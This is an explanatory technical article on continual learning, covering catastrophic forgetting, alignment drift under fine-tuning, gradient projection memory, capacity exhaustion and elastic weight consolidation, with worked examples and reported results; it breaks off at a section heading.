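# Running out of room to learn: protected subspaces and loss of plasticity over many model updates

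## Why updates are constrained, and what can go wrong

Continual learning is the training of one neural network on a sequence of data sets that arrive over time, rather than on everything at once. With large language models, the sequence usually starts after a developer has trained the model on general text and then trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The developer keeps changing the same weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's outputs) as new facts, languages, codebases or customers come along. An update is one round of this further training or editing. A system can also adapt without changing its weights, by keeping notes in an outside store and reading them back. The agents that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys mostly adapt this way. They face a version of the same difficulty, though its classic form comes from changing weights.

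In gradient descent, the training program measures the model's error (the loss) on a batch of current data, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss fastest, makes those changes, and repeats. This process doesn't use old data, but it changes the same weights that produced the old answers. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) describes quickly forgetting most earlier learning as the default behaviour of networks trained this way. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and the result goes back to McCloskey and Cohen (1989). Even retraining on all the old data alongside the new doesn't fully prevent it. When Hess and colleagues did this over five image-recognition tasks, accuracy on the first task still dropped sharply at each switch to a new task before recovering.

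### Alignment drift

Safety behaviour is stored in the same weights, so further training can damage it too. Fine-tuning a model on maths problems can weaken its refusals even though the problems contain nothing harmful. Alignment drift is this gradual weakening of trained safety behaviour and values as a model is updated for other purposes. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat it as a form of forgetting, with safety training as the first task and the user's data as the second. The aim is to learn the second task without raising the loss on the safety data. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 school maths problems, after which its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, was 66.0%. When they mixed in 250 stored safety examples and trained the model to reproduce its original outputs on them, the rate was 0.5%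 and the maths test score was about three points lower.

Even a short sequence of updates can do a lot of damage. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, and its combined score for refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6. The order of the updates also matters. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on three harmless tasks in all six possible orders. Attacks succeeded more often on both models after training than before, and much of the variation in attack success was associated with which task came last.

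Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measure drift using the safety basin, the region of weight space around an aligned model in which it stays safe. They nudge the weights in many random directions and average the remaining margin of safety into one score. Drift at update $t$ is the original model's score minus the score after that update. One round of training on 3,000 random examples from a harmless instruction data set lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 78.5 to 57.0 and raised its attack success rate from 2.1% to 12.7%.

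Drift can improve alignment as well as weaken it. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 15 aspects of alignment after ordinary supervised training on maths or code. The average shift was about five percentage points, and improvements were nearly as common as declines. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check moved the same measures by only about 1.5 points. So the size of the problem depends heavily on the model, the training method and the test.

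*RefusalGuard* (2026) disputes that forgetting fully explains drift, citing experiments in which ten harmful examples quickly broke down the internal structure behind refusal. Those experiments are closer to an attack than to routine updating, and the objection seems weaker for harmless data. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which safety training erodes general ability, and also treats interference between old and new learning as one cause among several. Forgetting is still a reasonable working model of drift, but a method that preserves task skills may not preserve safety equally well. Another reservation is that the safety sequences studied by Guo, Ruellan and Bach and their co-authors run to only three or four updates, far fewer than hundreds.

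### Stability against plasticity

A developer could stop all forgetting by freezing the weights, but the model would then learn nothing. Stability is the model's ability to keep performing on what it learned earlier, and plasticity is how well it learns new data within a fixed training budget. Every method of protection has to balance the two, which is known as the stability-plasticity trade-off. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes stability from immutability, since losing an ability is a failure only if the ability was still worth having. For example, losing an old refusal policy is not a failure if its developers now want to revise it.

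Let $a_{t,i}$ be the score on task $i$ after update $t$. Researchers usually measure retention of task $i$ over a sequence of $T$ updates as $a_{T,i}-a_{i,i}$, the final score minus the score just after learning, which is negative if the model has forgotten. They measure the gain from learning the task as $a_{i,i}-a_{i-1,i}$. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) averaged both quantities over sequences of 5 to 15 tasks. When they scored how well the model's internal representations separated the classes, retention and gain were negatively correlated in all 150 configurations, with a mean of −0.74. (The 150 are combinations of ten models with different clustering methods and metrics, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.) The correlation was weak and of mixed sign when they scored the model's actual answers. A bad score on an old task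 is also weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge, because retraining only the output layer after plain sequential training closed about three quarters of the gap to a model trained on all tasks jointly.

### Which changes leave old answers alone

The core of most layers in a network is a matrix multiplication. The layer receives a list of numbers, the input vector $x$, and multiplies it by its weight matrix $W$. Here is a layer with three inputs and two outputs:

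$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wx=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Let $x$ be an input from an old task, with (1, 1) as the response to keep. A new task brings the input $x'$ = (1, 0, 1), for which the first output should be larger. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) builds on the fact that the gradient for such a layer is the output error times the input, so each row of the weight change is a multiple of the input. Suppose the training step adds 2$x'$ = (2, 0, 2) to the first row of $W$. The first output for $x'$ rises by 4, as intended, but the first output for $x$ also rises by 2, because the two inputs overlap in their first coordinate. The response to $x$ changes from (1, 1) to (3, 1), even though $x$ was not in the new data.

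A direction is a line through the origin, such as all multiples of $x$. A subspace is everything one can reach by adding up multiples of some set of directions. Its dimension is the number of independent directions in that set, which is also the rank of a matrix whose columns are those directions. Projecting a vector onto a subspace means finding the part of it that lies inside the subspace. The remedy is to subtract the part of the intended update that lies along $x$. For the update (2, 0, 2), that part is (1, 1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1, 2), which is at right angles to $x$. If training adds this remainder to the first row, the output for $x$ changes by 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, while the output for $x'$ still rises by 3, three quarters of the intended correction.

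The row changes that leave the layer's response to $x$ unchanged form a plane, the null space of the old input. More generally, if a layer takes $n$-dimensional inputs and the protected inputs span $r$ dimensions, $n-r$ free dimensions remain. Once the layer has learned $x'$ and protects it as well, only one free direction remains, (1, −1, −1), and protecting a third independent input would use it up. Even while that direction is free, the layer can't change its response to (2, 1, 1). This input is the sum of $x$ and $x'$, so the response to it must be the sum of the two protected responses, even if a new task needs a different one.

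### Hard and soft protection

Hard constraints forbid movement along protected directions, as in the example. Gradient projection memory, the method of Saha and colleagues, is the standard case and takes its protected directions from the inputs to each layer. Others take them from gradients. Sun and colleagues start from the approximation

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta+\Delta)\approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta)+\langle g,\Delta\rangle$$

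where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\Delta$ for the change to them, $g$ for the gradient of the old loss, and the angle brackets for the sum of products of matching entries. A change at right angles to $g$ makes the last term zero. The approximation leaves out curvature, so this guarantee holds only for small steps.

Soft constraints allow updates in every direction but add a penalty to the loss for changing the model. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known importance penalty, penalizes each weight's squared distance from its old value, multiplied by an estimate of how much the old task depends on that weight. Other penalties apply to changes in the model's outputs. Elcock and colleagues added one of these to supervised training and, at the strongest setting they tried, cut average drift from 4.68 to 2.29 points, but the penalty limited beneficial changes as well as harmful ones.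 Replay also works through the loss, by mixing stored old examples into the new data. Hess and colleagues group it with the penalties as attempts to approximate training on all tasks together.

The two families have opposite weaknesses. Sun and colleagues object that soft constraints shrink an update without removing the harmful part. Hess and colleagues point out that projection confines each new task to a smaller subspace than the last and struggles when tasks have overlapping inputs, as in (2, 1, 1) above. In practice, people combine the two approaches. For example, SafeAnchor projects gradients away from safety directions, penalises changes in output on safety prompts, and replays safety data when a test score drops too far.

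### Four failures

*Capacity exhaustion* occurs under hard constraints when too few free dimensions remain for the model to learn a new update. In the toy layer, no free dimensions remain after three independent inputs, so every gradient projects to zero.

*Stiffness* is the corresponding problem for soft constraints. They never block a direction completely, but the penalties from successive updates add up until new data can hardly move the weights. In the simplest case, each of $n$ past updates pulls a weight toward the same old value as strongly as the new data pull it toward a new one. The weight then moves 1/($n$+1) of the way to the new value, which is half the distance after one past update and a tenth after nine.

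*Leakage* is change to protected behaviour that occurs because the protection is approximate. Suppose the old task really had two inputs, (1, 1, 0.1) and (1, 1, −0.1). The direction (1, 1, 0) accounts for 99.5% of their combined squared size. A method with an energy threshold of 95% protects just enough directions to cover 95% of that size, so it would protect only this one. The "safe" step (1, −1, 2) then raises one old output by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2. These changes are small, but the next update can add to them. A stricter threshold would also protect the third coordinate and stop the leak, but the correction for $x'$ would then shrink from 3 to 1. Tightening protection against leakage therefore brings exhaustion nearer.

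*Loss of plasticity without any protection* is a decline in learning ability that long training causes by itself. "Loss of plasticity" alone means any decline in learning ability, so it also includes exhaustion and stiffness. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports loss of plasticity without any protection in language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters, trained on eight languages in rotation with nothing protected.

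From outside, three of these look alike at first, because the model learns new material badly. The mechanisms do imply different symptoms and different responses to a test:

| Failure | Old skills | New learning | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity exhaustion | Intact | Poor, and worst on inputs that resemble protected ones | Learning returns when developers lift the protection; giving the new data more weight in the loss does nothing |
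| Stiffness | Largely intact | Fades gradually | Learning improves with a weaker penalty, or with more weight on the new data |
| Leakage | Decline first, a little with each update | Normal | The damage shrinks when developers protect more directions |
| Loss of plasticity without protection | No fixed pattern, since an unprotected network forgets anyway | Slower within the same budget | There is no protection to lift, and an earlier copy of the model learns the same data faster |

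A run of poor results on these tests may only mean that the later tasks were harder. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues avoid this problem by periodically training a copy of the model on the same held-out language, then discarding the copy. For safety, "intact" should also be read broadly, to include answering harmless requests as well as resisting attacks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that replaying refusals as ordinary training examples lowered attack success on Mistral-7B to an average of 51 points below the original model, which alone would suggest that the old behaviour was well protected. But refusals of harmless requests on a difficult test set rose by 53 points.

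The same penalty can be too weak for one task and too restrictive for another, even when a model is updated only once. Alssum and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation to protect safety through a single update. After maths training, attacks still succeeded 44.8% of the time, so the penalty didn't prevent most of the damage. After code training, the attack success rate was only 8.7%, but the model scored 8.5% on the coding test, compared with 20.7% after unprotected training.

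## How protected directions use up a layer's free dimensions

Capacity exhaustion is the failure that developers can most nearly calculate in advance. A layer has a fixed number of input directions and each protected update uses some of them, so simple arithmetic gives the number of updates that fit. That number depends mostly on how much successive updates overlap, though overlap has drawbacks too.

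### Why a gradient lies in the span of the inputs

The toy layer in the previous section relied on the fact that each row of a weight change is a multiple of the input. The derivation is short. Suppose a layer with weight matrix $W$ should turn the input $x$ into the target $y$, and the loss is half the squared error:

$$L=\tfrac12\|Wx-y\|^2$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only output $i$, and it does so in proportion to the input entry $x_j$. The derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is therefore $\delta_i x_j$, where $\delta=Wx-y$ is the error vector. Written as a matrix, the gradient is

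$$\nabla_W L=\delta x^{\top}$$

Row $i$ of this matrix is the input multiplied by the number $\delta_i$. For a batch of examples the gradients add up, so each row is a weighted sum of the inputs in the batch and therefore lies in their span. As Saha and colleagues point out, a different loss or a non-linear function after the layer changes only the error vector, which in a deep network comes from the layers above. Similarly, a convolutional layer applies one set of weights to many small patches of an image, and its gradient lies in the span of those patches.

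As in the toy layer, a weight change $\Delta W$ whose rows are all at right angles to an old input $x_{\text{old}}$ leaves the response to that input alone. In that case $\Delta W x_{\text{old}}=0$, so

$$(W+\Delta W)\,x_{\text{old}}=Wx_{\text{old}}$$

If this is true at every layer, the network's output on the old data stays the same. The first layer receives the same raw data and gives the same output as before, so the second layer receives the same input, and so on through the last layer. This argument fails if even one layer's output changes, because the next layer then receives a different input. *SPACE-LoRA* (2026) applies the constraint to low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small trainable matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix, and acknowledges this limit. The new adapter produces exactly zero response to any input inside the protected subspace, but old activations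 may lie partly outside that subspace, and changes in earlier modules can alter the inputs to later ones.

The argument also assumes plain gradient descent, which Saha and colleagues used. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, so the step can point partly along a protected direction even when the gradient doesn't. *SPACE-LoRA* avoids this by projecting the adapter's input matrix itself after each optimizer step.

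A layer's width, meaning the number of entries in its input vector, limits how many independent directions can be protected. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 independent input directions. Protecting one direction fixes the response of all 4,096 outputs along it, which removes 4,096 degrees of freedom.

### Gradient projection memory, step by step

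In the method of Saha and colleagues, the network learns the first update without any constraint. The program then runs a random sample of the training data (100 to 300 examples in their experiments) through the network and records the input vectors that each layer receives. For each layer, these vectors form the columns of a matrix $R_1$.

A layer's inputs usually vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Singular value decomposition finds these directions by factoring the matrix:

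$$R_1=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ are directions in the input space, all at right angles to one another. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ contains the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the total squared size, or energy, of the recorded inputs along direction $i$. The program keeps the smallest number of directions $k$ for which

$$\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2\;\ge\;\epsilon\,\left(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots\right)$$

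where $\epsilon$ is the energy threshold. These $k$ directions become the columns of a matrix $M$, which is the layer's gradient projection memory. The memory contains no training examples, which is an advantage when the old data are private.

During the second update, the program calculates the gradient $G$ in the usual way and then subtracts the part of each row that lies in the protected subspace:

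$$G\;\leftarrow\;G-GMM^{\top}$$

Once the network has learned the second update, the program records a new activation matrix $R_2$ and removes whatever the memory already covers:

$$\hat R_2=R_2-MM^{\top}R_2$$

It decomposes the remainder and adds to $M$ the fewest new directions needed for $M$ to capture a share $\epsilon$ of the energy in $R_2$. Every later update repeats these steps, so $M$ can grow but never shrinks.

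For example, suppose that 60%, 25%, 11%, 3% and 1% of the first update's energy lies along five directions. With a threshold of 95%, the program stores the first three, which cover 96%. If those three directions cover 80% of the second update's energy, and three new ones cover 12%, 5% and 3%, the program has to cover another 15 percentage points, so it adds the first two new directions. If the three stored directions had already covered 95% of the second update's energy, the program would have added none.

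This accounting rule is still in use. *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* (2026) uses it with a threshold of 0.95, but collects gradients instead of input vectors.

### How many updates fit

If each update to a layer of width 4,096 needs 200 directions, and no two updates share a direction, then 20 updates use 4,000 directions. That leaves 96, less than half of what the next update needs.

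Overlap stretches the budget. Let $n$ be the width, $r$ the number of directions per update and $s$ the share of each later update's directions that the memory already contains. Each later update then adds $r(1-s)$ new directions, and the number that fit after the first is about

$$\frac{n-r}{r(1-s)}$$

Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and each update protects 200 directions. The first update leaves 3,896 dimensions free. If 90% of each later update's directions are already protected, it adds 20 new ones, so about 195 more updates fit. With 50% overlap, only 39 more fit, and with 99% overlap, 1,948 more fit. If the updates share no directions, doubling the layer's width only raises the total number that fit from 20 to 40.

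These figures count the updates that the memory can protect, not the updates that the model can learn well. When 180 of an update's 200 directions are already in memory, the layer can change its response along only the other 20. That does no harm if the old responses also suit the new data. If the new data require different responses along the shared directions, the overlap still saves room in memory but prevents the layer from learning those responses.

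A constant overlap is also unrealistic. Saha and colleagues trained a small network on ten permuted-MNIST tasks, which use the same images of handwritten digits but shuffle the pixels in a different random order for each task. In the first layer, which has 784 inputs, the first task added 81 directions to the memory, the fifth added 57 and the tenth added 31. Each task took between 10% and 12% of the directions that were still free. The additions probably shrank because a larger memory covers more of any new task's inputs by chance, since random shuffling leaves little structure for the network to reuse. If each task kept taking the same share, the layer would never fill completely, but its free space would halve about every six tasks.

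### What projection costs the new update

If $m$ of a layer's $n$ directions are protected, projecting them out of a gradient that points in a random direction leaves, on average, $(n-m)/n$ of its squared length. With 78% protected, 22% remains. A small step along the projected gradient lowers the loss by approximately the step size times this remaining squared length, so at the same learning rate, the first step makes about 22% of the progress of an unconstrained step.

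If a gradient lies entirely inside the protected subspace, projection removes all of it, even when other directions are still free. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *TRGP* with a second task that has the same labels as the first but inputs with the opposite sign. In the earlier toy layer, the old input (1, 1, 0) produces (1, 1). The new input (−1, −1, 0) should also produce (1, 1), but it produces (−1, −1). Every row of the gradient is a multiple of (1, 1, 0), so projection removes the whole gradient and the weights never move, although replacing $W$ with $-W$ would solve the new task perfectly. In a second example, the two tasks have inputs at right angles, so projection removes nothing.

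Lin and colleagues conjecture that projection harms learning most when the new task is strongly correlated with old ones. The protected subspace could be the same size whether or not the tasks are correlated. Their method, trust-region projection, lets a new task rescale the frozen weights of the old tasks most closely related to it.

Real image tasks seem to be nearer to the bad case than a random gradient would suggest. Saliencro, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BISECT*, ranked the input directions of a vision transformer, a common type of image model, by how much energy earlier tasks had along them. The least-used 30% of directions held only 5.5% of a new task's energy, whereas a task with randomly oriented inputs would have had about 30% there. More than 80% was in the most-used 35%. They also prove a bound for an adapter whose input directions stay fixed during training. The size of the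 gradient that reaches its trainable part is at most

$$\|\nabla_Y L\|\,\sqrt{E}$$

where $\nabla_Y L$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs and $E$ is the new task's energy along the permitted directions. If these directions hold 5.5% of the energy, the bound is 23% of what it would be with all of them available.

A layer can still learn when the gradient is small, but it needs larger weights. When only 5.5% of an input's energy lies in free directions, producing a given change in the output takes a weight change about 4.3 times as large as it would without the constraint. Large weights also amplify any traces of old inputs that remain along those directions, which increases the risk of leakage.

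The effect on accuracy varies by data set. Saliencro and colleagues compared InfLoRA, a method that confines adapters to an approximate null space, with plain adapters trained in sequence. InfLoRA did better on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of objects. It did worse on ten tasks drawn from ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, reaching 49.35% accuracy against 52.96% for the plain adapters. This is only moderate evidence that a lack of usable gradient was the cause, because final accuracy reflects both forgetting and poor learning, and the comparison comes from researchers proposing a rival method.

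Hess and colleagues note that projection also rules out changes that would have improved performance on old tasks. If a later update contains better data on an old subject, the layer can't use that data to correct its protected responses.

### How full the 2021 networks became

Saha and colleagues reported how much of the maximum possible memory their networks had used by the end of each sequence of tasks. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were tiny by current standards, but few papers report such detailed counts. After ten permuted-MNIST tasks, the memory was 69% full. After 20 tasks from miniImageNet, each with five classes of photographs, it was 76% full. It reached 78% after only five tasks when each was a different data set: photographs of objects, house numbers, handwritten digits, printed letters and clothing.

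The last two sequences used nearly the same network. The five data sets filled slightly more of it than the 20 miniImageNet tasks did, even with a lower energy threshold. Saha and colleagues concluded that dissimilar tasks fill the memory faster, and warned that it would reach a maximum "after which no new learning will be possible". They expected network size to limit learning on sequences of hundreds of such tasks.

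The warning follows from the method's design, as none of the experiments continued until every layer was full. The overall fill level also didn't predict how well a network learned. A network that was 78% full averaged 91.2% accuracy over its five data sets, compared with 91.5% for a network trained on all of them together. On miniImageNet, a network that was 76% full scored 60.4%, compared with 69.5% for joint training. Forgetting was close to zero in both cases. The larger gap on miniImageNet may partly reflect lost plasticity, but joint training also lets the network learn general features from all 100 classes at once, so the gap doesn't measure lost plasticity alone.

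A total over layers also conceals a lot. The maximum memory for a layer of width $n$ is an $n\times n$ matrix, so each layer counts in the total in proportion to its squared width. In the permuted-MNIST network, the first layer accounts for 97% of the total, and the reported 69% is in effect the fill level of that layer alone. Saha and colleagues published counts by layer for one run of this sequence and one run of CIFAR-100, in which they split 100 classes of small photographs into ten tasks:

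| Sequence | Layer | Width | Protected directions after ten tasks | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | First | 784 | 543 | 69% |
| | Second | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| | Output | 100 | 88 | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional 1 | 48 | 22 | 46% |
| | Convolutional 2 | 576 | 417 | 72% |
| | Convolutional 3 | 512 | 473 | 92% |
| | Fully connected 1 | 1,024 | 769 | 75% |
| | Fully connected 2 | 2,048 | 1,012 | 49% |

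The second layer of the permuted-MNIST network had no free dimensions left after six tasks. From then on, training could change only the first layer and the output layer. The network still averaged 93.9% accuracy over all ten tasks, against 96.7% for joint training, so those two layers had enough room to learn the remaining tasks.

On CIFAR-100 the total comes to about 57%, but the third convolutional layer had only 39 free directions left, and the last three tasks had used 26, 34 and 26. These numbers were probably this high partly because Saha and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.003 with each task to limit interference. The number of directions added to this layer fell from 197 for the first task to 14 for the seventh, then rose again as the threshold approached 1. An eleventh task would have had a threshold of 1.000, at which the program protects every direction the sample uses at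 all.

The low figure for the last fully connected layer may be misleading. The program sampled 125 images per task, and each image gives this layer one input vector, so no task could add more than 125 independent directions, however varied its inputs were. Each task added between 93 and 113, close to that limit. A larger sample might well have filled the layer faster.

A later count, from a larger type of model, looks much less alarming. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that after ten varied tasks the most saturated layer still had about 314 null directions. The paper describes the null space as a region of low energy, not a finite, empty container. The disagreement is partly about definitions. If "free" means "carrying little energy", a direction can remain free after an update has used it lightly, whereas gradient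 projection memory never releases a direction it has stored. A low-energy direction may still carry some old behaviour, so the two kinds of count are not directly comparable.

### How separate classifiers can hide exhaustion

Of these sequences, only permuted MNIST used one output layer for all tasks. In the others, each task had its own final classifier, the network received the task's identity at test time, and training did not constrain the new task's classifier.

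Such a network can appear to learn even when its shared layers are completely full, so that every gradient in them projects to zero. The new classifier can still learn to combine the existing features into the new labels, and its accuracy may be respectable if the old tasks produced good general features. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues described in the previous section, retraining the output layer alone closed most of the gap to joint training.

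A better test would include a control that freezes the shared layers from the start of the update and trains only the new classifier, because accuracy alone can't show whether the shared layers are still learning. If the full method does no better than this control, the shared layers are no longer contributing anything new. This matters for language models, which normally use the same output layer for every task and so don't get a new, unconstrained layer with each update.

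Tests with a shared classifier don't isolate the effect of running out of free dimensions either. Saha and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST one digit at a time and had it choose among all the digits seen so far. Average accuracy was 70.7% at the end, and accuracy on earlier digits had fallen by an average of 26 points. Most of the lost accuracy was due to forgetting, and the researchers thought some replay of old data would be unavoidable in this setting.

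### Budgets fixed in advance

Gradient projection memory lets early updates take as much room as they need and leaves the remainder to later ones. Another approach divides the room before training starts. Chaudhry, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces*, do this in the layer just before the classifier. If the layer has width $m$ and the developer expects $T$ tasks, the program generates $m$ random directions at right angles to one another and gives each task

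$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{m}{T}\right\rfloor$$

of them, rounding down. When the network works on a task, it projects the layer's features onto that task's directions and discards the rest, so it needs to know which task it is facing.

The last task gets as many directions as the first, and the limit is known from the start. In a layer of 256 units, the width that Chaudhry and colleagues used for digit recognition, each of 20 tasks gets 12 directions. With 300 tasks, each gets zero under the formula. In the layer of width 4,096, a plan for 1,000 updates would leave four directions for each. Tasks get separate directions even when they overlap, so two nearly identical tasks take up twice the room of one. If the number of tasks exceeds $T$, Chaudhry and colleagues suggest widening the layer, to $2m$ for $2T$ tasks.

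The guarantee applies only to that one layer. The tasks' gradients are at right angles there, but become less so as they pass back through the earlier layers, which all tasks share. To limit this, Chaudhry and colleagues replay a few stored examples and keep the weight matrices orthonormal, which preserves angles between vectors. On 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, projection alone reached 50.3% accuracy, projection with replay reached 61.2%, and adding orthonormal weights raised this to 64.3%. Replay alone reached 59.6%, so most of the improvement over projection alone came from the stored examples.

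A network that grows can also run into a fixed limit. *Expandable and Differentiable Dual Memories with Orthogonal Regularization for Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (Moon and Cho, 2025) adds two memories to an image network. Each memory is a set of slots, each containing a key vector and a value vector. The network compares its current features with the keys and retrieves a weighted average of the values. After every task, the program freezes the slots that changed most and adds the same number of new ones. In one of the two memories, a penalty pushes the trainable slots towards right angles with the frozen ones.

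The vectors in that memory have 256 entries, so at most 256 of them can be at right angles to one another. Moon and Cho therefore state that no more than 256 slots may be frozen, though the memory can have more slots in total. The strict limit is slightly lower, because 256 independent frozen keys would leave no direction for a new one. But frozen keys that overlap use up fewer dimensions than there are keys.

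Moon and Cho's growth formula exceeds this limit. It starts at 1,000 slots and reaches 1,677 after 20 tasks. The program adds one slot for each slot it freezes, so 677 slots would be frozen by then, and the frozen count would pass 256 at the third task. They give a maximum total of about 1,706 slots, which is 256 divided by their freezing rate of 0.15. They seem to have applied the rate for a single task to the entire memory.

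The method still worked past the limit because the penalty is a soft constraint. When too many slots are frozen, the penalty can no longer reach zero, but training continues. Adding the penalty to the basic version of the network raised accuracy on ten CIFAR-100 tasks from 32.5% to 34.0%, although the growth formula implies 522 frozen slots by the end of that sequence. Under a hard constraint, 256 independent frozen keys would have prevented any further learning in the trainable keys. Adding more slots wouldn't have helped, because their vectors would also have had 256 entries.

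## How importance penalties accumulate

An importance penalty lets weights change in any direction, but the penalty for changing a weight grows with each update that depends on it. How quickly the model becomes harder to change depends on how the training program estimates importance and how it adds up the estimates from successive updates.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived elastic weight consolidation from Bayes' rule. They treat training as a search for the most probable weights $\theta$ given the data. If the data consist of an old task A and a new task B, then

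$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)+\text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss on the new data with its sign reversed. The second is the posterior from the old task, or how probable each setting of the weights is given the old data. With the exact posterior, we could discard the old data and still find the weights that suit both tasks.

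Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centred on $\theta^*_A$, the weights at the end of task A. The curve is narrow for weights that the old task pins down tightly and wide for the others. Its width for weight $i$ comes from the Fisher information:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

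To estimate $F_i$, the program runs old inputs through the trained network, measures how much the log probability of the answer changes when the weight changes slightly, squares the result and averages over examples. Near a minimum, $F_i$ approximates the curvature of the old loss, so a high value means the loss rises steeply when the weight moves. The full Fisher information matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or $10^{18}$ entries for a billion weights, so elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

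The training loss for task B is then

$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_1(\theta_1-\theta^*_{A,1})^2+F_2(\theta_2-\theta^*_{A,2})^2+\dots\right]$$

where the brackets contain one term for each weight and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty works like a spring on each weight, with a stiffer spring on the weights that matter more.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected this to work because large networks have many settings of the weights that perform equally well, so a good solution for task B probably exists near the solution for task A. On permuted-MNIST digits, penalizing changes to all weights equally prevented the network from learning the second task properly, while scaling the penalty by each weight's importance let it learn the second task and keep the first. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, with each game's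 score capped at 1 point for human-level play. Agents without the penalty never reached a total of 1. Agents with it learned several games, but scored less than ten separate networks would have.

### Many past tasks pulling on one weight

Consider one weight that currently has the value $a$, while the new task would prefer $b$. Let the curvature of the new task's loss be $h$, and suppose that each of $T$ past tasks contributed an importance of $F$. The loss for this weight is

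$$\frac{h}{2}(\theta-b)^2+\frac{\lambda TF}{2}(\theta-a)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the share of the distance that the weight covers:

$$\frac{\theta-a}{b-a}=\frac{h}{h+\lambda TF}$$

If $h$, $\lambda$ and $F$ all equal 1, this is the $1/(T+1)$ from the earlier simple case, so after 99 past tasks the weight moves only 1/100 of the way.

A lower $\lambda$ only postpones this. For the weight to still move halfway to a new task's optimum after 99 tasks, $\lambda$ would have to be $1/99$. At that value, the second task would move the weight 99% of the way to its own optimum, leaving the first task with almost no protection. The safety experiments of Alssum and colleagues showed that the right value is hard to find even for a single update.

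Stiffness can also slow down weights that no old task needs. In plain gradient descent, a weight overshoots further with each step if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. After 99 past tasks, the curvature along the stiff weight is 100 instead of 1, so the largest safe step size is 100 times smaller. Any free weight that shares this step size learns more slowly. Optimizers that rescale the step for each weight, such as Adam, reduce this problem.

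Real tasks don't all depend on the same weights. If each task depends on a random 10% of them, then after 100 tasks a typical weight has accumulated importance from ten of them and can still move 1/11 of the way to a new task's optimum. The share of weights that no task depends on shrinks much faster, from 35% after ten tasks to about 0.003% after 100.

Some of this stiffening is justified. If 100 tasks depend equally on one weight but have different optimal values for it, training on all of them together would put the weight at the average of those values, and the hundredth task would move that average only 1/100 of the way toward its own optimum. No training method can find a value that works well for all 100 tasks. Stiffness does unnecessary harm when the importance values overstate how much the old tasks depend on the weight.

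### Errors in the importance values

Keeping only the diagonal makes the penalty too strong for some weight changes and too weak for others. Suppose an old task depends only on the sum of two weights, and changing them by $d_1$ and $d_2$ raises its loss by $\tfrac12(d_1+d_2)^2$. The diagonal penalty is $\tfrac12(d_1^2+d_2^2)$. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum and the loss unchanged, but the penalty is 1. Raising both weights by 1 increases the loss by 2, but the penalty is still 1.

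Kirkpatrick and colleagues found evidence that their own method protects some weights too weakly. They added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one Atari game. Noise confined to weights estimated to have no importance should have done no harm, but it lowered the score as much as noise spread over all weights in inverse proportion to their estimated importance. They concluded that the method is overconfident that some weights don't matter.

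Noisy data can produce the opposite error. Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, studied networks that classify emotions from EEG recordings of brain activity. They note that an average squared gradient is the square of the average gradient plus its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i^2]=\mathbb{E}[g_i]^2+\mathrm{Var}(g_i)$$

A weight whose gradient fluctuates because the recordings are noisy can receive a high importance value even if the old task barely needs it. Importance values add up, so the inflated value makes that weight harder to change in every later update.

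### Huszár's objection

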